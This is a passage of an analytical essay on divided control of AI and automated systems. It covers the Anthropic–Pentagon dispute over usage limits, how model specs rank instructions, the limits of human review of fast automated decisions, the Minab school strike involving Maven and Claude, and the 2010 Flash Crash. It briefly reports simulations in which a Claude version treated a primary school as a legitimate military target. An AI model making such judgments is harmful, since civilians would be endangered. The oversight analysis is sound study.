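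A refusal takes away less control when the buyer has alternatives. Hegseth said that the Department had many other vendors, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement against Anthropic. But if the handful of firms that can build such models all imposed the same ban, their terms would work like a law that no legislature had passed. This is a real possibility in a market as concentrated as the one Cen and colleagues mapped, and I find it the most convincing part of the Department's case.

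Under the Department's preferred term, the Department itself would also judge whether a use is lawful, at least until a court hears a case. Amodei objected that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing law doesn't address. A promise to stay within the law offers little protection against uses the law doesn't cover.

Even if every premise held, the argument would support buying from someone else, which Lin said the Department was free to do, but it doesn't obviously support penalising the supplier. The Department replies that ending its own contract isn't enough, because Claude can still reach it through its contractors' products. That is a fair reason to keep Claude out of work done for the military, but it can't justify Hegseth's ban on unrelated business.

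### The developer's argument

Anthropic's side of the case runs as follows:

1. A developer knows better than its customers what its model does badly.
2. If it supplies the model for a use that it knows to be unsafe, it shares responsibility for the harm.
3. Nobody should have to share responsibility for something they had no power to refuse.
4. So the developer must be able to refuse some uses.

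The claim to superior knowledge is half right. Amodei told the Department that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and were no attempt to second-guess military expertise. But the Department tests Claude on its own scenarios and can see how its staff use it, while Anthropic can't. Each side knows something that the other doesn't. Superior knowledge is also a better argument for a duty to warn than for a veto, since a customer who has heard the warning can weigh it against other risks. (A customer in a hurry may weigh it badly, of course.)

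Technical knowledge also supports Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons much better than its ban on surveillance. The company opposed autonomous weapons mainly because Claude wasn't reliable enough for them, which can be tested and could change with a better model. Its objection to surveillance was partly technical, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, but it was mostly a judgment about what a democracy should permit. Knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority on that question.

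The premise about shared responsibility is stronger. Most people would blame a supplier that knowingly sold a product for a job it was unfit to do. If so, the supplier must be able to refuse. But this only gives it a right to stay out of the project, which is much weaker than a right to run it. Legislatures also limit the freedom to refuse, as the Defense Production Act does. Hegseth's threat to use that act is hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic was a danger to the supply chain.

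The power Anthropic was defending was modest in practice. It couldn't see whether the Department kept to the two bans, so it relied on the Department's word. It had leverage mainly when the Department wanted a new model or a new contract.

### Refusing before an operation and during one

Both arguments depend on timing. If a developer refuses a use before deployment, the operator can find another supplier or plan without the tool. During an operation, the operator may be unable to do either, and people may die because the tool stopped. The case for letting a developer refuse is therefore much stronger during contract negotiations than during a mission. Anthropic seems to have accepted most of this. It said it had never tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner", and it offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

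| Way of refusing | When it takes effect | In the Claude dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to supply | Before any use | Anthropic offered to help with the switch |
| A term in the contract | Before use, if the operator obeys it | Two bans, which Anthropic could not enforce technically |
| Behaviour trained into the model | During use, when a request triggers it | The commercial Claude refused some of the health agency's requests |
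| Switching off or altering a running model | During use, when the developer chooses | Anthropic had no means of doing this on military systems |

Trained behaviour is the awkward case because the developer chooses it months earlier, but the operator may discover it only when the model refuses. Disclosure and realistic testing can reveal most of these limits in advance, but not all. The D.C. Circuit's concern about unpredictability therefore deserves some weight, even though the evidence about Claude Gov was thin.

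Exceptions can also turn a limit set in advance into a decision made during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, though, offering exceptions would have involved a company executive in decisions during a mission. A ban without exceptions would have interfered less, because commanders could have planned around it.

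A workable rule is therefore that the developer may refuse uses before it supplies the model, and should disclose any refusals it has trained in. It should not add limits or grant exceptions while an operation is running. This rule wouldn't determine which uses the two sides should agree on, but it would make them argue about those uses beforehand.

### The collision over Überlingen

A fatal mid-air collision in 2002 showed the danger of not settling whose instructions take precedence. On the night of 1 July, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were on crossing paths at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

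The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) on the two aircraft ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller's screen didn't show these orders. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, killing all 71 people on board.

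Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, concluded in their 2004 report that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. By then the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had tightened its procedures. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order even if a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

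The rule gives precedence to the system that has fresher information and coordinates the two aircraft, but only for the short time when that matters. A controller stops being responsible for keeping an aircraft clear of the traffic that its TCAS manoeuvre affects, and resumes that responsibility afterwards. Because responsibility shifts along with control, the rule respects the Department's principle that whoever answers for an outcome should control it.

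The comparison is limited because pilots and controllers both wanted to avoid a collision and needed only to know whom to follow, while Anthropic and the Department disagreed about which uses were acceptable. Aviation also had an outside body that could write one rule for everyone. Congress would be the most natural body to do that for military AI in the United States.

### How developers rank instructions

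Developers have written rules for whose instructions their models should prioritise when several parties give conflicting ones in the same conversation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses that build on Claude (which it calls operators, though many are integrators), then to users. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators can adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further within the limits the operator allows.

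The order isn't absolute. An operator can restrict Claude to certain topics but can't turn it against the basic interests of the users it is serving. Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. It should also refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical. On questions of safety and oversight, however, Anthropic's official decision-making has the final say. The constitution's reason is that current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that Anthropic is wiser. The Department's argument is similar, but it puts the Department in the developer's place.

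OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, has a similar chain of command. OpenAI's most basic rules come first, and nobody else can override them. OpenAI's other system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from the businesses that use its models ("developers"), then instructions from users, and finally default guidelines that any of the others can change. Text that the model only reads, such as a web page or another program's output, has no authority unless someone higher up grants it.

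In both documents, the company that trained the model ranks above every paying customer. A customer as powerful as the Department can try to negotiate a different order. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, so specialised models could be trained differently. A small business that pays to use the standard model has to accept the ranking.

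## How far people can review decisions made at machine speed

Even when a developer and an operator agree on what an AI system is allowed to do, somebody still has to check that its decisions are sound. The system can make decisions much faster than people can check them.

### Review time per decision

Suppose *n* review teams share *N* decisions over a period of length *P*. On average, each decision gets

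*t* = *n* × *P* ÷ *N*

One team reviewing 1,000 decisions in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams sharing the work would have about 14 minutes. Spending a full hour on every decision would take 42 teams working around the clock, or 125 teams working eight-hour days.

A team can divide its time unevenly. If it spends only 30 seconds on each of 900 routine decisions, it has almost ten minutes left for each of the other 100. This works well when the reviewers can tell which 100 deserve attention, but it doesn't help them catch an error that looks routine.

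### When reviewers have to ask another organisation

When several firms control a system, reviewers often have to ask another firm for something they need. Suppose a bank's software holds back 1,000 suspicious transfers a day. The bank has ten teams of reviewers, so it can give each transfer the ten minutes that a proper check takes. But one transfer in twenty raises a question that only the software vendor can answer, such as why the software gave it such a high risk score, and the vendor takes four hours to reply.

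Write *r* for the time the check itself takes, *w* for the wait and *D* for the deadline. The review fits only if

*r* + *w* ≤ *D*

If the bank has promised its customers a decision within two hours, those 50 transfers will miss the deadline. Hiring more reviewers at the bank won't help, because the delay is at the vendor.

If the bank has promised a decision within 24 hours, a four-hour wait is fine, as long as the vendor can keep up. Suppose the vendor has a single help desk that takes 40 minutes to answer each question. Even working non-stop, the desk can answer only 36 questions a day. If 50 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 14 a day.

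If no reviewer answers before the deadline, the bank's software applies a default and either releases the transfer or refuses it. Whoever chose that default has in effect decided all the cases that nobody finished reviewing.

For the 200-millisecond card payment in the first section, *r* alone exceeds *D*, however many people the bank employs.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

People can oversee a fast system by approving each decision, by watching the stream of decisions and stopping it when something looks wrong, or by setting limits in advance for the software to apply.

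| Form of oversight | Human time it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | Grows with the number of decisions | People approve without really checking |
| Supervising, with a power to stop | Someone always watching, however many decisions there are | Errors pile up before the halt, and isolated errors go unnoticed |
| Limits set beforehand | None per decision | Nobody foresaw the case, or somebody overrides the limit |

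The number of wrong decisions a faulty system makes depends on how long it takes to stop it. Suppose a system makes ten decisions a minute and a fault makes two of them wrong. If an analyst notices after ten minutes and needs one more to halt the system, it makes 22 wrong decisions. If the analyst must first spend half an hour getting the vendor's permission, it makes 82. So the organisation that watches the system should also be able to stop it without asking permission.

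Supervision suits decisions that people can undo. A bank that wrongly blocks a card can unblock it the next morning and apologise. A supervisor who notices a mistaken missile strike afterwards cannot undo it and can only prevent further mistakes.

Limits set beforehand work at any speed, which is why stock exchanges use automatic trading halts. A military could bar its software from proposing a building as a target unless someone has compared it with a recent satellite image. But such a limit only catches errors that someone foresaw. It also depends on the record keepers, because the software can't reject an old record unless they include the date it was last checked.

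### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

An organisation can still formally require human approval after it has stopped giving people time to review each decision. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described how the US health insurer Cigna handled some claims. Its software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna would pay for. If they didn't match, the claim went to a doctor to refuse. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

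That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign off 50 refusals, without opening the patients' files.

Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and didn't stop anyone from getting care, because the review came after treatment. The point about care is fair, but a refusal could still leave the patient with the bill. This kind of failure can happen without advanced AI, since the software only matched codes, and without divided control, since Cigna ran the software, employed the doctors and saved the money.

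An outside body is easier to fool. Under the WISeR programme, Medicare requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal that its vendors issue. That rule protects patients only if Medicare also knows how long the clinicians spend on each refusal.

### Whether reviewers catch a machine's errors

Even with enough time, people who see a machine's answer tend to favour it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and the EU's AI Act mentions it in its rules on human oversight.

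In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the right grade about 80 per cent of the time, regardless of experience. When it was wrong, experience helped a lot, but the most experienced group was still right only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the least experienced.

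Training people about AI does not necessarily fix this. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered judging AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. Only half of their recommendations contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large.

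Reviewers can also adopt an AI system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to 90 per cent of the time.

There is limited evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7 per cent of cases bad advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure didn't make this happen more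 often, but it seemed to make the experts rely more heavily on the bad advice when they followed it.

The rarity of errors probably matters more than any of these studies suggests. Researchers plant errors in a quarter or half of the cases, whereas a system good enough to use might be wrong once in a hundred. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers may therefore become less attentive as a system becomes more accurate.

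Human review can still be useful, and is most useful when the reviewer knows something that the machine doesn't. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to beat both when the people alone were better than the AI.

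In most of these experiments, the reviewers could check the evidence themselves. A radiologist who doubted the suggested grade could look more closely at the mammogram. When several organisations share a decision, the reviewer may see only a record that another organisation wrote, and reading it more closely will not show whether it is accurate.

### Tracking and tracing

Human control may require more than a human signature. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven count the people and institutions around a machine as part of the system, and set two conditions for control.

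*Tracking* means that the whole system responds to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation. For example, the presence of children in a building must be able to change what the system does.

*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and its possible effects. That person must also be able to see that others could rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

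Neither condition requires somebody to approve every decision, since good limits set in advance could be enough to meet both. A system could still fail both even if a person has to press "approve".

Dividing control makes tracking harder because one organisation may hold the relevant fact while another makes the decision. It also makes it unclear whose reasons the system should respond to. In the card example, the bank and the shop want different things from the same score, and no system can fully satisfy both. Organisations with conflicting interests therefore have to agree on what the system must respond to before anyone can test whether it does.

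Tracing is difficult because the necessary understanding is often split between organisations. An engineer at the supplier may know what the software checks but not what the operator is using it to decide, while the operator's staff know what is at stake but misunderstand the software. Neither then knows enough to see the danger. But the condition only requires that someone be in a position to understand, so a supplier can help the operator meet it by stating plainly what its product doesn't check. Adding another person to approve the output would achieve much less.

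The theory's weakness is that it gives no thresholds, so after any accident a critic can argue that the system failed to track something. The two conditions are more useful for working out which link in a chain failed than for certifying a system as safe.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most careful count of the dead is in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Airwars, a London group that tracks recent conflicts, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children. Iranian state media put the total at 168.

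Outsiders can check the evidence for some facts about the strike. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017. Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026) adds that a 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch, and that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base on the day of the strike. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike.

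How the school became a target is much less certain. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so nearly all of that story comes from anonymous officials talking to journalists.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, keeps the database from which the US military develops targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, the database was built in the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

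In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and wrote a note about it in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the people who later planned the strike. This is one of the better-supported parts of the story. A US official separately told the AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years earlier, and that the discovery had not spread widely enough between agencies.

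It isn't clear which agency should have corrected the school's record. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries Washington Post reporting, states that every target in the database has an agency responsible for updating it. A person familiar with the process said that for the school, this was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East.

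People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA's data still labelled the school building a military target when the data reached Centcom (*US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*). Centcom's officers then reportedly prepared the strike without checking the label against newer images.

Cohen reports for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that databases flagged intelligence about potential Iranian targets as severely out of date. Two of his sources said senior commanders ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says analysts had been unable to update all of the information.

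If CNN's sources are right, the military already had what it needed to set a limit in advance. The database could flag old records, and a firm rule could have kept those sites off the list until someone rechecked them. Without such a rule, commanders under pressure could treat the flag as advice.

US military doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Centcom used it here. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign.

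Several people should have checked the target before the strike. Just Security lists the DIA, Centcom's targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander who approves the strike, and argues that they share the legal duty to verify a target. Four reviewers who each miss 30 per cent of errors will all miss the same error less than 1 per cent of the time, but only if their mistakes are independent. Their mistakes are not independent when everyone reads the same wrong record. If the record wrongly lists a building as naval, for example, a lawyer can correctly conclude that a naval building is a lawful target and still miss the error.

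### What Maven and Claude did

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how officers can use it to identify a target, choose a weapon and order a strike. At the time of the strike, Maven also included Anthropic's Claude, which was added in late 2024. Anthropic was the developer, Palantir was the integrator, the US military was the operator, and the DIA supplied data.

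Officials cited by Torpey say the military fed the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. A former defence official cautioned in the Washington Post's report that the US had been compiling Iranian targets for decades, and the official would have been surprised if the site wasn't already on a list. Both accounts could be true, since Maven can rank a target that people entered years ago.

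Accounts of Claude's part vary more. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as a tool that scans and summarises documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder reported that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts may differ partly because "suggesting" is ambiguous, since a model that sorts an existing list can suggest a site without having found it. Nobody has published evidence that Claude processed the record of the school.

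Anthropic and Palantir both declined to comment to the Washington Post in March. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His not knowing is plausible, because Anthropic can't see what military users ask the models it hands over. For the same reason, Anthropic can't find out whether Claude contributed to the deaths unless the operator chooses to tell it. The military was already replacing Claude because of the contract dispute. It had finished by October, according to a Palantir executive quoted in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026).

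### Human error or too much trust in AI

In the first weeks after the strike, officials mostly blamed people. Those who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the analysts who had missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to record them. Albergotti argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school.

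In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review gave Bloomberg a different account. According to Torpey's summary, they named over-reliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated images. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it's not clear why.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some anomalies.

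These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People let the record go out of date, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, other people then relied on software to catch the error. Palantir may be right that checking the data was not its job, but nobody would have checked it, much as Gaube and colleagues feared in their hiring example.

The main disagreement is about whether Centcom's staff would have checked the site more carefully without Maven, and no public evidence settles it. Officials who took part in the review had better access than the sources who spoke in March, but blaming a vendor's software could also take some pressure off commanders. Old data has caused such errors without AI. Just Security cites the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly involved an outdated map.

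Palantir's new features suggest that a software check that might have prevented the strike was feasible. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. His explanation fits this case well, because an integrator generally builds what its customer orders.

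A capable model would not necessarily have spotted the school unprompted. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that in simulations by the testing company Vals AI, a later version of Claude, Opus 5.5, treated a primary school in Iran as a legitimate target 69 to 72 per cent of the time. These simulations used a different model, so they can't show what happened in February, but they weaken Albergotti's claim that AI was unlikely to make this error.

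The wider record of Maven is also mixed. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The accuracy figures are about recognising objects in images, so they don't cover the problem at Minab, where a label had been wrong for years.

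### Whether there was time to check

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. The 86 seconds calculated earlier is 24 hours divided by 1,000 targets and does not measure review time. Nobody has published how long anyone spent reviewing the school. Many people shared the review, which began long before the strikes. Albergotti describes a process in which reviewers look at planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack and can ask for a computer comparison of old and new images. He could not establish whether anyone asked for one at Minab.

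Still, the pace seems to have mattered, since Bloomberg's sources said it left less time for additional confirmations. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", though he was speaking about AI-supported targeting in general.

The school, however, had been in the same place for about a decade. If comparing a fixed site with recent images took an hour, 25 teams working eight-hour days could have checked 1,000 sites in five days. The US was adding hundreds of sites to the list in the weeks before the war, so it could probably have checked buildings that had been on the list for years. A truck carrying a missile launcher is different because it may drive away before reviewers finish. For the school, the military's staffing and choice of deadline seem to explain the missing check better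 than any limit on how fast people can read.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked to prevent this sort of error. Torpey reports that its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's group had gone from ten to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. The Intercept (2026) reports that one of the Pentagon's main offices for this work, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the AP that the cuts had ended its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that US forces must not strike.

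Klare cites a White House count of 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Centcom's one remaining specialist, working eight hours a day, would have had about 84 seconds to look at each target. The earlier group of ten, splitting the targets among them, would have had 14 minutes for each.

### Whether anyone had meaningful control

The system failed to track the reason that mattered most. One part of the US government had evidence that the building was no longer a military site, and anyone could have found the school online, but neither fact changed the decision. Outsourcing alone can't explain the failure, because both the tool containing the analyst's note and the target database belonged to US intelligence, and agencies of one government can be as poorly connected as rival companies.

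Tracing is harder to assess because the public doesn't know who approved this target, although approval usually comes from a three-star commander. If commanders overrode warnings about old data, they could have understood the danger and known that they would answer for it. The strike may then have met the tracing condition while failing the tracking one, because somebody could fairly be held responsible for a system that didn't respond to the facts.

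Users who wrongly thought that Maven would catch stale records couldn't judge how much checking was left for them. A clear statement from Palantir about what Maven didn't check might have corrected this, if it had reached them. It is not publicly known whether Palantir gave one.

### The UN's findings and the Pentagon's inquiry

In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Torpey quotes the mission's finding that the US had not done "everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". In the mission's view, the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators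 wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Just Security's analysis, which relied on the preliminary US inquiry, found a war-crimes conviction unlikely if no one in the chain knew the building was a school, but it found a probable breach of the duty to verify targets. The report about ignored warnings makes the mission's finding of recklessness easier to support, although those warnings apparently concerned old data in general, not this school.

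The Pentagon's inquiry has moved slowly. According to Cohen, an initial assessment had indicated within a week of the strike that the US was responsible. An officer from outside Centcom then investigated and submitted a report in April. On 19 May, Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

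Cohen's sources also said that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that the DIA normally carries out after such a strike, and that Centcom had restricted access to the interviews with those involved. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the DIA's review, and that the delay came from failures that went back years. But officers who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used those interviews to avoid repeating the mistake. The AP notes that after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

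## When rival organisations' automated systems act on each other

At Minab, the people and the software seem to have relied on the same wrong record. Harm can also arise when every system has good data and does what its owner wants. In the first section's example, a shop's payment software and a bank's fraud score together blocked an honest customer's card. An inspector could have passed both systems, because the harm came from how they reacted to each other.

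A harmless case from 2011 shows the arithmetic. The biologist Michael Eisen described on his blog how two booksellers on Amazon came to ask millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. Every day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that this seller didn't own the book and would have to buy a copy to fill an order. Either rule is sensible on its own, but together they multiplied the price each day by

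0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At that rate, the price of a $100 book rises above $23 million in about seven weeks. The asking price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before someone intervened. No one lost money because the book never sold at those prices. In financial markets, however, other software may trade at whatever price the systems produce.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The main US share indices were already down about 4 per cent on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when they fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together. Their joint findings of September 2010, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, are still the standard account.

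The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 share index or protect against a fall in it. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Its software was set to target sales equal to 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours over one of similar size earlier that year.

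Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within seconds and avoids large holdings. Together these firms rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts, so they soon began to sell what they had bought, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

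All this reselling raised the volume, and the fund's software responded to higher volume by selling faster. Suppose other investors trade *B* contracts a minute, and each contract the fund sells changes hands *k* times within that minute. If the fund sells *x* contracts a minute, the total volume is *B* + *kx*, so a steady rate of selling requires

*x* = 0.09 × (*B* + *kx*), or *x* = 0.09*B* ÷ (1 − 0.09*k*)

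With *B* at 10,000, the fund sells about 990 contracts a minute if each one changes hands once, and 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. If each changes hands more than about eleven times, the selling keeps accelerating until the fund has nothing left to sell. The real market was more complicated, but the joint report describes the same loop. The software treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, when much of that volume was the same contracts being resold.

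At 2:45:28 the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, told the SEC in a letter that the last six points of the fall took five milliseconds. The exchange's own software then stopped trading for five seconds. During the pause, people and programs could enter or cancel orders, and prices soon began to recover. The fund's software kept selling until about 2:51, as prices rose.

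The pause covered only futures. Shares trade on other exchanges, where many firms' systems had stopped automatically because prices were moving so fast. Stopping was prudent for each firm, since its data might have been wrong, but it left very few buyers. Some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expected to use. A few well-known shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000.

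The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices 60 per cent or more away from those at 2:40. They chose the 60 per cent threshold after the event. A trader who had bought at 61 per cent below the earlier price lost a bargain they would have kept at 59 per cent below. Anyone who had already resold shares from a cancelled purchase now owed shares they didn't have.

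### Who answered for the crash

CNNMoney (2010) noted that many reports had identified the fund company as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. The company said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day and had not intended to disrupt the market. The joint report didn't name the company or accuse it of breaking a rule. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

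CME Group (2010) disputed the weight the regulators gave to the fund's order. It pointed out that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of that day's volume, but rapid reselling inflates volume. It also pointed out that the fund had sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising. This is a stronger point, although the 35,000 or so sold as prices fell were still a very large amount. CME Group had a reason to defend the market it runs.

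The high-frequency traders also had a defence. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined individual trades and found that these firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. They neither panicked nor set out to cause a crash, and no rule obliged them to do more to prevent one. But the researchers added in an article for the LSE Business Review that the firms tended to sell just before prices dropped and took on little risk compared with the size of the selling.

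The fund, the trading firms and the exchange could each explain their own conduct fairly well. In Bovens's terms, they gave accounts to a forum, but the forum had little to punish.

Five years later US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders without intending to trade, so that others see false supply or demand and move the price. The CFTC (2015) complaint alleged that Sarao used software to place layers of sell orders and profited from the price swings. It also alleged that, for a time on the day of the crash, his false orders made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders.

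Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. A court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and he admitted contributing to an "extreme order book imbalance" on several days including 6 May, as the CFTC announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped the government catch others. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

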